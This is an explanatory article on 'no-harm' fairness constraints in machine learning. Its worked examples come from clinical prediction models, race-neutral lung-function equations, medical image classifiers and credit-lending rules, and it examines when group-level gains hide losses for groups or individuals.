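Suriyakumar and colleagues then trained models on six datasets to predict sleep apnea, heart disease or death in hospital. They grouped people by age and sex in five datasets and by age and HIV status in the sixth. They tried three ways of using these attributes: a separate input for each attribute, an input for each combination, and a separate model for each combination.

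Like the 2019 method for sleep apnea, their test assumes that no group is worse off than under the pooled model unless held-out data show otherwise at the 10% significance level. They also tested for envy-freeness.

The standard approach in medicine is a logistic regression with a separate input for each attribute. On four of the six datasets, it produced a significant violation on error rate for at least one group. The paper's results table lists violations on five datasets, but some of its counts of gains and violations add up to more than the number of groups, so four is the safer figure.

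None of the three approaches avoided harm in every dataset. In one dataset of patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood, the standard set-up harmed older men. Using an input for each combination of age and sex removed that harm but harmed older women instead. In another dataset, separate models raised the error rate for HIV-positive patients over 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that checking each model is the most reliable way to avoid such harm.

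### A model for patients with kidney injury

Their most detailed case concerns 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury who received continuous dialysis. About half died. The model uses 78 features, such as laboratory results, to predict which patients will die. Adding sex and race lowered its total error rate by 1.4 percentage points, but the gains differed between the six groups.

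The table also shows two other measures. Ranking is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual death rates. All gains are in percentage points, and a minus sign means a loss.

| Group | Pooled model wrong | Model with sex and race wrong | Gain in accuracy | Gain in ranking | Gain in calibration |
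|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 59.0% | 55.5% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| White women | 23.9% | 21.9% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Women of other races | 27.0% | 20.4% | 6.6 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Black men | 26.7% | 29.4% | −2.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| White men | 30.0% | 21.9% | 8.1 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Men of other races | 23.4% | 25.3% | −1.9 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Everyone | 28.5% | 27.1% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Black men and men of other races lost accuracy, and Suriyakumar and colleagues report both losses as statistically significant, but the evidence is weak. The test data covered a fifth of the patients, about 413 people, or 69 per group on average. In a group of that size, a loss of 2.7 points is about two patients. If two patients lost a correct prediction and nobody gained one, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25. The paper does not give the size of each group, so a reader cannot repeat the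 test.

Black women gained 3.5 points, so the model passes the no-harm check for them, although it is still wrong about more than half of them.

Which groups lose also depends on the measure. Black men lost accuracy, but the model became better at ranking them by risk. White men gained the most accuracy, but their predicted risks became less well calibrated. A doctor deciding whom to see first would care most about ranking, while a family asking about a patient's chances would care most about calibration.

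The simplest fix is to use the pooled model for Black men and men of other races, and the new model for everyone else. This brings the two groups' error rates back down to 26.7% and 23.4%. The hospital would still have to ask patients their race to know which model to use. A model trained only on a group's own data did even better for some groups, improving accuracy by 33.1 points for Black women and 15.6 for Black men, by the paper's figures. These groups are small, so such large gains may be partly due to chance.

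The repair protects each group's average, but individual patients can still get worse predictions. A Black man would lose a correct prediction if only the new model had got him right. White men keep the new model, and based on the two error rates, up to 21.9% of them could have lost a correct prediction. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that their condition "is not an individual-level guarantee". They recommend that patients who are told about a group's gain also be told how much their own predictions changed.

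### Groups that a test misses

A violation can go unnoticed if nobody tests the affected group. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) used similar data on kidney patients but divided them by age and sex. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points for women over 45 and 1.6 points for men over 45, and did not change for younger patients. None of these groups lost accuracy, but the results cannot show how accuracy changed for Black men because the groups were not divided by race.

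Harm to a group can also go unnoticed because the group is too small. The six groups in the kidney study require 36 comparisons, so the Bonferroni correction that Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend lowers the significance level of each test to 0.28%. A group with eight members in the test data could then lose every correct prediction, and the loss would still not be statistically significant in an exact McNemar test.

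Even a much larger group may be too small for a hospital to detect a loss of accuracy. Suppose a new model changes 10% of a group's predictions from right to wrong and 7.3% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 2.7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a single test at the 10% significance level, the hospital would need about 1,070 members of that group in its test data, which is more than half the number of patients in the entire kidney study.

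*On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) reverses the burden of proof with a test that presumes the model harms at least one group unless the data show that every group gains by a chosen amount. Few datasets can provide that evidence. With 50,000 records, an analyst can verify a gain of one percentage point in every group only if the model uses at most three yes-or-no attributes, which define eight groups. This limit applies when the analyst assumes nothing about the data, so real data may be easier to test.

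With 19 such attributes, even a dataset covering all 8 billion people in the world would be too small. It would be split into more than 500,000 groups of about 15,000 people each, and if only one group were worse off, it could be any of them. Cornelis and colleagues derive a stricter limit, which 17 attributes already exceed.

Cornelis and colleagues consider a hospital that wants to predict which patients will stay more than three days. Adding age and race to the model produced 58 more correct predictions among White patients in the test data and 23 fewer among non-White patients. The test data covered 13,337 people in four groups. They asked whether any statistical test could reliably tell a gain of 0.2 points in every group from no gain in at least one. In the worst case, every possible test would be wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the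 hospital would probably keep the model without age and race. If the hospital had instead presumed that the new model did no harm, the same uncertainty would have favoured adopting it.

### Removing race from lung-function equations

In spirometry, a common breathing test, a patient blows as hard as possible into a device that measures how much air comes out in the first second and in total. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations for this value also adjusted for race. According to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025), Black people have 12% to 15% lower lung function than White people of the same age, sex and height. The initiative's 2022 equations leave race out and predict roughly a weighted average of the old values. The American Thoracic Society,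 a professional body for lung specialists, recommended them in 2023.

Suppose a Black man and a White man of the same age and height each breathe out 3.0 litres in the first second. The old equations might predict 3.5 litres for the Black man and 4.0 litres for the White man, which puts them at 86% and 75% of their predicted values. If the new equations predict 3.8 litres for both, each is at 79%. If anything below 80% counts as impaired, the Black man is now classified as impaired, although his lungs have not changed. A White man who breathes out 3.1 litres goes from 78% to 82% and no longer counts as impaired.

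Both sets of equations use the same measurements, so anyone with the records can work out whose label changes and no experiment is needed. Projections from a national health survey suggest that the switch could reclassify breathing impairments for 12.5 million of the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can complete the test properly. One broad type of impairment, in which the lungs move too little air but the airways do not seem narrowed, would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among White people.

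Several institutions base decisions on these labels. The table shows the projected effects in the United States.

| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more a year | $0.52 billion less a year |
| Eligibility for firefighting | 754,000 fewer people | 1.27 million more people |
| Average wait for a lung transplant | 4.3 days shorter | 1.1 days longer |

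The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply. The transplant figures are for the 2020 waiting list, and they group Black patients with Asian patients and White patients with Hispanic patients. Since 2023, the system that ranks patients for lung transplants has not used spirometry.

Switching to the race-neutral equations would violate a no-harm constraint on disability payments, because White veterans would lose, and one on eligibility for firefighting, because Black applicants would lose. If the race-neutral equations were the default, returning to the old ones would violate the same constraints, because the gains and losses would be reversed, so neither change is a Pareto improvement on either outcome.

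A constraint on predictive accuracy could miss all of this. Across the whole population, the two sets of equations are about equally good at ranking people by their risk of symptoms, hospital admission or death, with differences of at most 1.1 percentage points. The payments and jobs change because the new equations move people across fixed cut-offs, even when they barely change how well the test predicts illness.

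Group averages also hide how unevenly losses and gains are spread within each group. Payments to White veterans would fall by about 1% on average, but 99% of White veterans would lose nothing, while the other 150,000 would each lose $1,991 or $4,110 a year. About 216,000 Black veterans, or roughly one in ten, would receive more. A Black veteran who wants to become a firefighter could gain a payment but become ineligible for the job.

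### When a new diagnosis is a benefit

For some outcomes, it is unclear whether an increase is a gain or a loss. Surgeons are less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient when they use the race-neutral equations. Some patients may miss an operation that would have cured them, while others may avoid serious complications. The number of operations does not show which effect is larger. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) reports that adjusting for race does not improve predictions of complications after surgery.

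The old equations also seem to have hidden some real disease. Ekström and Mannino (2022), in *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, studied Black people whose lung function was normal by the standard for Black people but impaired by the standard for White people. Compared with Black people who were normal by both standards, their rate of breathlessness was 48% higher and their mortality was almost twice as high. But people with weaker lungs tend to do worse wherever the cut-off is, so the result does not show that the new cut-off is the right one, or that a diagnosis would help these patients.

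The size of the change also depends on the old equations. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023), switching to race-neutral equations raised the number of Black people classified as having restriction (lungs that hold too little air) by nearly 40%. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Russell, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a sixfold rise in the share of Black patients with restriction at an Atlanta hospital, from 6.1% to 36.6%. The hospital's old equation for men's lung volume dated from 1964, and its laboratory lowered the expected volume by 12% for Black patients. The new lung volume equations come only from White populations, so they are not race-neutral in the way the spirometry equations are.

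Russell and colleagues examined 7,877 patients, nearly nine in ten of whom were Black. For the volume of air breathed out in the first second, the switch moved 1,031 Black patients from normal to abnormal and 53 White patients from abnormal to normal. No patient in either group went the other way. The group averages describe the individual changes well because the switch moves everyone of the same race in the same direction.

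The study's summary reports no change for White patients on a test of how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood, but 31 of the 529 went from normal to abnormal and 21 from abnormal to normal. Results changed for 52 patients, although the number with abnormal results rose by 10. Russell and colleagues left out Asian patients because there were too few of them, so the study cannot show whether the switch affected them differently.

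The repair for the kidney model used whichever model was more accurate for each group. In lung testing, however, the equations that make Black people more likely to qualify for disability payments also make them less likely to qualify for firefighting jobs. A government could use a different equation for each purpose, but the same person could then count as impaired when claiming a payment and healthy when applying for a job. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, instead want specialists to re-evaluate the cut-offs used in these decisions. For firefighting, that would mean finding out how much lung function the work requires and applying the same standard to everyone.

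## Diagnosis from medical images without loss to any group

A model that reads medical images may be more accurate for men than for women, or for younger patients than for older ones. Many methods for fixing this train the model to perform equally well for every group, but it can reach equality by getting worse for the group it served best, and sometimes it gets worse for everyone. Tan and colleagues consider this unacceptable in medicine. Their method is meant to narrow the gap without making any group worse off than under a pooled model.

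### Equality by making a model worse

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain levelling down with a model that predicts who will develop lung cancer. Suppose its recall, the share of future cases that it flags, is 80% for White patients and 60% for Black patients. The developer can flag more Black patients, which raises their recall to 70% but also causes more false alarms. If any further false alarms would be unacceptable, the developer can close the remaining gap by flagging fewer White patients until their recall falls to 70%. The model then misses 100 more of every 1,000 White patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient benefits from this change.

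Common methods tend to produce this result because they require equal recall without specifying how high it should be. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing a borderline prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, so the way to equalize recall with the least loss of accuracy is to change borderline predictions in both groups, raising recall in one and lowering it in the other. Raising Black patients' recall all the way to 80% would mean overriding predictions made with higher confidence.

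Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found this pattern in both. They add that developers usually report only the gap between groups, so readers cannot tell who lost or whether the loss was necessary to help anyone.

A method can narrow the gap between groups even while doing worse for the group it is meant to help. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained models on photographs of celebrities to recognise 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses or a smile. They compared seven existing fairness methods with similar models trained without them. All seven lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex, by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points, and six also lowered it for the better-served sex. The table shows how three of the methods changed recall.

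| Method | Recall, worse-served sex | Recall, better-served sex | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training images | 57.1% → 59.7% | 72.3% → 67.4% | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Penalty for unequal scores | 61.3% → 52.3% | 73.9% → 56.1% | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup, which interpolates between groups | 72.9% → 44.3% | 80.9% → 47.9% | 8.0 → 3.6 |

FairMixup leaves the smallest gap of the three methods, but the model then detects fewer than half of the positive cases in each group. Only reweighting helps the worse-served sex, and it harms the other.

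Zietlow and colleagues explain the losses by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise comes from inconsistent labels, bias from a model's inability to fit its training data, and variance from the extra errors it makes on new data. The gap between groups A and B is

|(noise_A + bias_A + variance_A) − (noise_B + bias_B + variance_B)|.

Large image models fit their training images almost perfectly, and each image usually has only one label, so noise and bias are close to zero. The gap in error rates between groups then comes almost entirely from variance, which does not show up in errors on the training images. A method that enforces equal error rates on those images has nothing to correct, because both groups' error rates are already near zero. It can still narrow the gap on new images by making the model less accurate overall, since a model that guesses at random performs equally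 badly for every group.

More varied data can reduce variance. When Zietlow and colleagues added synthetic faces that blended similar photographs, accuracy rose slightly for both sexes, from 90.1% to 90.4% for one and from 94.5% to 94.6% for the other. But recall for the worse-served sex fell from 61.3% to 58.3%, so the change would satisfy a no-harm constraint on accuracy but violate one on recall. The researchers recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-served group and collecting more data on that group.

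The same problem occurs with medical images. Tan and colleagues tested a method called FSCL+, which removes information about the patient's sex from what the model learns, on images of skin lesions. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it. FSCL+ narrowed the gap between the sexes, but AUC fell from 82.8% to 81.8% for the worse-served sex and from 85.5% to 82.5% for the other.

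### Whether equality is worth a loss

Strict egalitarians could reply that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. On this view, levelling down improves a situation in at least one respect, even if it benefits nobody. Critics object that an outcome can only be better if it is better for someone. They point to cases like a lifeboat that will sink with all three passengers unless one goes overboard. Strict equality favours letting all three drown.

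Philosophers still dispute whether this objection succeeds, but most egalitarians value people's welfare as well as equality, so they can reject a more equal diagnostic model if it would miss more cancers.

Levelling down may also have indirect benefits. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's marriage law was in dispute, as a step towards letting same-sex couples marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly weaken a model for the group it serves best, to press its owner to fix it for everyone. But levelling down can also be a way to resist equality. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1971.

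Levelling down might also be justified when one group's advantage uses up something that others need, such as a college's sports budget. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that accuracy in cancer screening is different, because detecting a man's tumour does not prevent the same model from detecting a woman's. They conclude that levelling down is rarely justified in current machine learning practice.

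Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires each group's recall, or another rate that matters, to reach a chosen level. Lowering White patients' recall does not help meet this requirement. On the income data, the approach raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without changing men's. Overall accuracy is usually lower than under a method that equalises the two groups' rates by raising one and lowering the other.

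A minimum rate is weaker than a no-harm constraint in one way, because it doesn't compare a new model with the default. If the minimum is 75%, a new model passes even if it lowers White patients' recall from 80% to 76%.

The two requirements can also conflict when resources are limited. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) considers decisions that allocate a fixed number of resources, such as follow-up scans. It proves that raising the lowest group's recall as far as possible then makes recall equal across groups. As long as one group has lower recall than another, moving scans to it from the better-off group raises the minimum. If the default already uses every scan, the better-off group ends up with lower recall than under the default, which a no-harm constraint forbids. To help one group without harming the other, the hospital would need more scans or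 a model that finds more cases with the same number of scans.

### A Pareto-optimal model can still harm a group

Different ways of avoiding levelling down can favour different models. Suppose a hospital has a default model for two groups and can replace it with either of two others. The table shows their error rates.

| Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 10% | 30% |
| Option one | 20% | 20% |
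| Option two | 10% | 25% |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Option two dominates the default because it lowers group B's error rate and leaves group A's unchanged. Option one is better than option two for group B but worse for group A, so neither dominates the other. If these are the only models available, both options are Pareto-optimal.

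A rule that minimises the error rate of the worst-served group selects option one, whose highest error rate is 20%, compared with 25% for option two. But option one doubles group A's error rate, adding 100 errors for every 1,000 members. If the groups are the same size, it makes as many errors in total as the default and moves some from group B to group A. The no-harm constraint rules out option one and allows only option two as a replacement for the default. This protects group A, but group B has 50 more errors per 1,000 members than it would under option one.

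Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, use the rule that picks option one. They say that a model does "no unnecessary harm" if it is Pareto-optimal. They choose the Pareto-optimal model with the lowest risk, or average loss, for the worst-served group. The extra errors in group A count as necessary because no available model gives group B an error rate of 20% with fewer errors in group A.

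They also prove that requiring exact equality would not help any group further. If an available model gave every group the same risk, that risk could not be lower than the highest group risk under the minimax model, because the rule would then have chosen the equal model instead. No group would therefore have a lower risk under the equal model. If a policy still demands equality, Martinez and colleagues advise starting with the minimax model and worsening it for the better-served groups, a step they leave to policymakers.

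To find the minimax model, their algorithm gives each group a weight and trains a model to minimise the weighted sum of the groups' risks. It then gives more weight to the groups with the highest risk and trains again. If all the weights are positive, the best model for a given set of weights is Pareto-optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a lower weighted sum. The final model does not need the patient's group as an input.

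The losses for better-served groups can be large. In *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019) applied an earlier version of the method, which picks the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest gap between groups, to more than 10,000 images of skin lesions, treating each diagnosis as a group. The model classified 53.8% of melanomas correctly, up from 32.7% with ordinary training, but its accuracy on ordinary moles fell from 96.0% to 83.5%. Moles are far more common in this collection, so for every 1,000 images the model got about 10 more melanomas right and 101 more moles wrong.

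Many patients would accept this trade, since an unnecessary biopsy is less serious than a missed melanoma and they do not know in advance whether they have a mole or a melanoma. But it breaks a no-harm constraint for people with moles. If the groups were men and women, members of the losing group would know beforehand that the change was bad for them on average.

### Group experts with the pooled model as a fallback

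Tan and colleagues' method is closer to option two. Like the 2019 method for sleep apnea, it gives groups their own models when that helps them, but doing so is harder with images. In an image model, a network usually turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a simple classifier then makes the diagnosis from those numbers.

Tan and colleagues also gave each group its own classifier while keeping the pooled model's representation. On the skin images, this lowered AUC for the worse-served group from 82.8% to 82.2% when they divided patients by sex, and from 75.1% to 73.7% when they divided them by age.

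They therefore changed the representation too. Tan and colleagues deliberately add information about a patient's group to the representation, whereas many fairness methods try to remove it. While the main network learns, a second network predicts each patient's group from the representation, and the training favours representations that make this prediction easy. The method also learns a central point for each combination of group and diagnosis, such as older patients with a malignant lesion. It moves each image closer to the centre for its own combination and further from the others. Each group then gets its own classifier, trained only on that group's images. Tan and colleagues call the representation and classifier together a demographic expert.

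An expert for a small group may still do worse than the pooled model. The final step therefore chooses between the two for each group, using validation images, which are kept out of training. A "greedy" rule picks whichever model does better for the group. This improves the result for the worst-served group as far as the two models allow.

The other rule also tries to make the groups' results more equal. Let v_g be 1 if group g gets its expert and 0 if it gets the pooled model. The group's accuracy is then

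acc_g = v_g × expert_g + (1 − v_g) × pooled_g,

where expert_g and pooled_g are the accuracies of the two models for that group. The rule minimises

gap − λ × average accuracy,

subject to acc_g ≥ pooled_g for every group. Here gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups, and λ determines how much overall accuracy counts. Since each v_g is either 0 or 1, this is an integer programme. It is easy to solve exactly because two groups allow only four combinations of models, and even five groups allow only 32.

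The hospital can always satisfy the constraint by using the pooled model for everyone, since each group's accuracy then equals its accuracy under the default. A method can therefore pass without improving anything. For example, this selection step would discard the separate classifiers that did worse on the skin images and return the pooled model, which passes.

### Results on skin, chest and eye images

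Tan and colleagues tested the method on the same collection of skin images, on 51,450 chest X-rays, and on eye scans from 3,300 patients, some with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The table shows the AUC of the pooled model and of their method, averaged over three training runs.

| Images | Patients divided by | Worst-served group | Best-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Sex | 82.8% → 83.5% | 85.5% → 86.1% |
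| Skin | Age | 75.1% → 76.0% | 88.2% → 88.2% |
| Chest | Race | 81.7% → 82.2% | 82.1% → 82.4% |
| Eye | Sex (greedy rule) | 80.5% → 81.2% | 82.9% → 83.5% |
| Eye | Sex (integer programme) | 80.5% → 81.2% | 82.9% → 82.9% |
| Eye | Race | 78.1% → 78.6% | 84.7% → 84.7% |

When the chest X-rays were divided by sex, AUC for the worse-served sex rose from 81.5% to 81.9%. No group in the table lost on average, but the gains are small, at most 0.9 points. In the eye data, the pooled model's AUC for the worse-served sex varied by 1.2 points between training runs, more than the method's gain of 0.7.

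The constraint also leaves large gaps in place. On the skin images, the gap between age groups shrank only from 13.1 to 12.2 points. Martinez and colleagues found no significant differences by age in the same collection in 2020, but their model distinguished seven diagnoses, while this one only separated malignant from benign lesions. Whether a group appears badly served can therefore depend on the classification task.

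Of the eight methods Tan and colleagues compared, only theirs never fell below the pooled model on AUC, either overall or for the worst-served group. The comparison favours their method, because no other method could fall back on the pooled model. On the eye scans, separate classifiers for each sex, without the new representation, improved AUC more for both sexes, raising it to 84.2% for the worse-served sex and 84.6% for the other. The similar numbers of men and women in the eye data may have helped. A hospital that wants to avoid harm should therefore test this simpler approach too.

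The individual runs on the eye scans show how the two selection rules work. The table gives each model's AUC on the test data, but the rules selected models using the validation data.

| Run | Group | Pooled model | Expert | Greedy rule chose | Integer programme chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81.19% | 81.45% | Expert | Expert |
| 1 | 2 | 83.80% | 83.66% | Expert | Pooled |
| 2 | 1 | 79.98% | 80.38% | Pooled | Pooled |
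| 2 | 2 | 82.90% | 83.83% | Expert | Pooled |
| 3 | 1 | 80.45% | 82.17% | Expert | Expert |
| 3 | 2 | 82.02% | 83.13% | Expert | Pooled |

In run 3, the integer programme kept the pooled model for group 2, although the expert was 1.1 points better on the test data. Using the expert would have widened the gap between the groups from 0.15 points to about one point. On the test data, the programme's choice satisfied the no-harm constraint because group 2 did no worse than under the default. It was not Pareto-optimal, because the expert would have helped group 2 without harming group 1. Option one in the earlier example is Pareto-optimal but violates the no-harm constraint, so neither requirement implies the other.

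### New patients and new errors

The selection step enforces the constraint only on the validation data. In run 1, the greedy rule gave group 2 the expert, but on the test data this group did 0.14 points worse than under the pooled model. In run 2, the rule kept the pooled model for group 1, although the expert was better on the test data.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid with so few patients. The validation set for the eye scans had 300, or about 150 of each sex. If half of those 150 have glaucoma, an AUC of 82% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but differences of a few tenths of a point can still easily be due to chance. The selection rules switch a group to its expert without requiring a minimum advantage or a significance test.

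More validation data would help only if future patients resembled the patients in it. Tan and colleagues say their method may fail if the two populations differ significantly. For example, a hospital might check the models on scans from one machine and later buy a machine that produces different images. The expert could then be less accurate than the pooled model for some group, and the hospital would not notice without checking new scans against confirmed diagnoses. The same could happen if the hospital started to see more patients at an early stage of the disease.

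Even if the constraint holds for future patients, it may not protect older women, because Tan and colleagues divided the skin patients by sex in one experiment and by age in another. Individual patients can also be worse off even when their group is not. Under option two, group A's error rate stays at 10%, but in a group of 1,000 the new model could correct all 100 of the default's errors and misdiagnose 100 other patients. As with sleep apnea, anyone with both models and the labelled images could count the newly misdiagnosed patients, but Tan and colleagues do not report the number.

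In the skin data for this test, the "benign" category includes basal cell carcinoma, a cancer that rarely spreads. A model that calls it benign is scored as correct, so a patient could go untreated without adding to any group's errors.

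## Lending rules and the credit scores of the groups they serve

A lender's decision can change the credit score on which it was based. A borrower's score rises if they repay the loan and falls if they don't, making the next loan harder to get. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) found that fairness rules for lenders can either raise or lower the scores of the group they are meant to help.

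### Active harm and relative harm

One model of lending has a single lender and two groups, one of them disadvantaged. People with higher credit scores are more likely to repay. The lender sets a cut-off score for each group and approves everyone above it, although separate cut-offs may face legal challenges. In the model, a refused applicant's score stays the same.

In the paper's simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who fails to repay loses 150. If ρ is the probability of repaying, the expected change in a borrower's score is

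75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if ρ, the chance of repayment, is above two thirds. The lender breaks even at a repayment chance of 80% if a failed loan costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, and at about 91% if a failed loan costs ten times as much. Liu and colleagues assume that the lender's break-even point is always higher than the point at which the average score change is zero, because a lender can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest.

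A lending policy causes active harm to a group if the group's average credit score falls. It causes relative harm if the average ends up lower than it would under a profit-maximising policy, which can happen even when the average rises. Relative harm therefore violates the group-level no-harm constraint when the profit-maximising policy is the default.

### The outcome curve

The outcome curve shows how a group's average score changes as the lender approves more of its members. The table gives an invented example for a group of 1,000 people. The lender approves 100 people at a time, starting with those who have the highest scores. A failed loan costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, and the last column shows the lender's profit as a multiple of what one repaid loan earns.

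| People approved | Chance of repaying among the last 100 | Change in the group's average score | Borrowers who fail to repay | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | +6.4 | 5 | 75 |
| 200 | 85% | +10.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 300 | 75% | +12.4 | 45 | 75 |
| 400 | 65% | +12.0 | 80 | 0 |
| 500 | 55% | +9.4 | 125 | −125 |
| 600 | 45% | +4.5 | 180 | −300 |
| 700 | 35% | −2.6 | 245 | −525 |

A profit-maximising lender approves 200 people. As the lender approves more, the group's average credit score rises until the next borrowers have less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, and then it falls. Approving 300 or 400 people is better for the group than the profit-maximising rule, approving 500 or 600 causes relative harm, and approving 700 causes active harm. The no-harm constraint allows the lender to approve 400 people, even though the last 100 loans lower the group's average.

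### When fairness rules help and when they hurt

Liu and colleagues study two fairness rules. The first, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates. The lender then picks the most profitable common rate, which lies between the rates it would have chosen for each group separately. If the disadvantaged group is small, the common rate stays close to the larger group's. For example, if the lender would approve 70% of a much larger group, the group in the table would end up near the last row, with a falling average score. A common rate of 30% or 40% would have helped it.

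The second rule, equal opportunity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group's members who would repay (equal true positive rates). This rule can also lead to too many loans, but often to fewer than equal approval rates would. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can raise the disadvantaged group's average score in cases where equal approval rates lower it. Their proof assumes that the two groups' score distributions are identical except that the disadvantaged group's is shifted downwards, and that the probability of repayment rises linearly with the score.

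Equal opportunity can also lead to too few loans. A profit-maximising lender may already approve a larger share of reliable borrowers in the disadvantaged group than in the other group, even though it approves fewer people there overall. To equalise the two shares, it may then cut lending to the disadvantaged group. Neither rule is better in general, since each can help where the other does harm.

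These results concern only the disadvantaged group, but a no-harm constraint covers both groups. In this model, requiring equal approval rates also causes relative harm to the better-served group whenever it lowers that group's approval rate. The people newly refused were all likely enough to repay that the lender would have profited from lending to them, so on average their credit scores would have risen.

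Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids this. The lender chooses the disadvantaged group's cut-off to raise that group's average score as much as possible within a limit on lost profit, and leaves the other group's cut-off unchanged. In the table, a lender willing to give up a quarter of its profit from the group would approve 300 people. This approach satisfies the no-harm constraint for both groups, but only if the lender can predict how loans affect scores.

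### The credit-score simulation

The simulation uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. Black people make up 18% of the simulated population and White people 82%. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of repayment at each score from records of whether people fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

When a failed loan cost the lender four times what a repaid one earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the average credit score of Black people, which is active harm. Equal opportunity changed their average about as much as the profit-maximising rule did, and neither caused active harm. When a failed loan cost ten times what a repaid one earned, neither fairness rule caused active harm. At that ratio, a profit-maximising lender requires a 91% chance of repayment and refuses many people who would gain from a loan,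 so a fairness rule has more room to help.

If credit scores understate how reliably a disadvantaged group repays, a profit-maximising lender approves too few of its members, and a fairness rule is less likely to lead to too many approvals.

### Counting the borrowers who lose

Suppose a new rule gives loans to 100 more people in a group, and 70 of them repay. Those 70 gain 75 credit score points each, or 5,250 in total, and the other 30 lose 150 each, or 4,500 in total. The net gain is 750 points, or 7.5 per new borrower, so the rule satisfies the no-harm constraint for this group even though 30 of its members end up with lower scores.

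If exactly two thirds of the new borrowers repay, the group's average score does not change, and the third who default are worse off. A rule that only adds borrowers can therefore harm up to a third of the new borrowers without violating the constraint. The limit would be one half if gains and losses were the same size.

In this model, a lender can identify everyone the new rule harms. A refused applicant's score would have stayed the same, so each new borrower who fails to repay is 150 points worse off than under the old rule, and each one who repays is 75 points better off. Every new borrower does one or the other, so the lender can count exactly how many are harmed. Liu and colleagues report group averages and leave individual outcomes to future work.

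When a new lending rule refuses people whom the old one would have approved, their average credit score can rise even though most of them are worse off. Suppose a lender has been approving too many people and now refuses 100 of them, 60 of whom would have repaid. Those 60 miss out on a total of 4,500 points, while the other 40 avoid losing 6,000. The average for the 100 is 15 points higher than it would have been under the old rule, but 60 of them have lower scores. The lender cannot tell which 60, because none of the 100 gets a loan.

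### When refusal has effects of its own

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application may slightly lower a person's score, and show how to add this effect to the model. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) reports simulations in which refusal lowers a score by 50 points. A borrower who repays is then 125 points better off than if the lender had refused, and one who fails to repay is 100 points worse off. Lending therefore raises the average score, relative to refusal, when more than 44% of borrowers repay, instead of 67%. The 100 extra loans in the example would now leave the new borrowers an average of 57.5 points better off than refusal would, but the same 30 people would still be worse off.

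The lender can still count them because refusal is assumed to affect everyone equally. In practice, one refused applicant may borrow from a relative, while another turns to a more expensive lender or falls behind on rent. Some of the 30 might have done just as badly without the loan, and some of the 70 might have done better without it.

An experiment would then give only a range for the share of borrowers harmed. If 70% of randomly approved applicants are up to date on their bills two years later, compared with 60% of those randomly refused, the loans may have harmed anywhere from none to 30% of the approved applicants.

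The simulation's data have the same problem. They record whether people fell behind on *any* account. Some borrowers might have missed a credit card payment and seen their scores fall even without the new loan, but the model would still count them as harmed by it.

### People the lender has never lent to

A lender observes repayment only for the people it approves. If it lowers its cut-off, whether it meets the no-harm constraint depends on people for whom it has no repayment records. It could extrapolate from borrowers just above the old cut-off, but their repayment pattern may not continue below it. It could also look at people with similar scores who borrowed elsewhere, but other lenders may have approved them for reasons the score does not capture.

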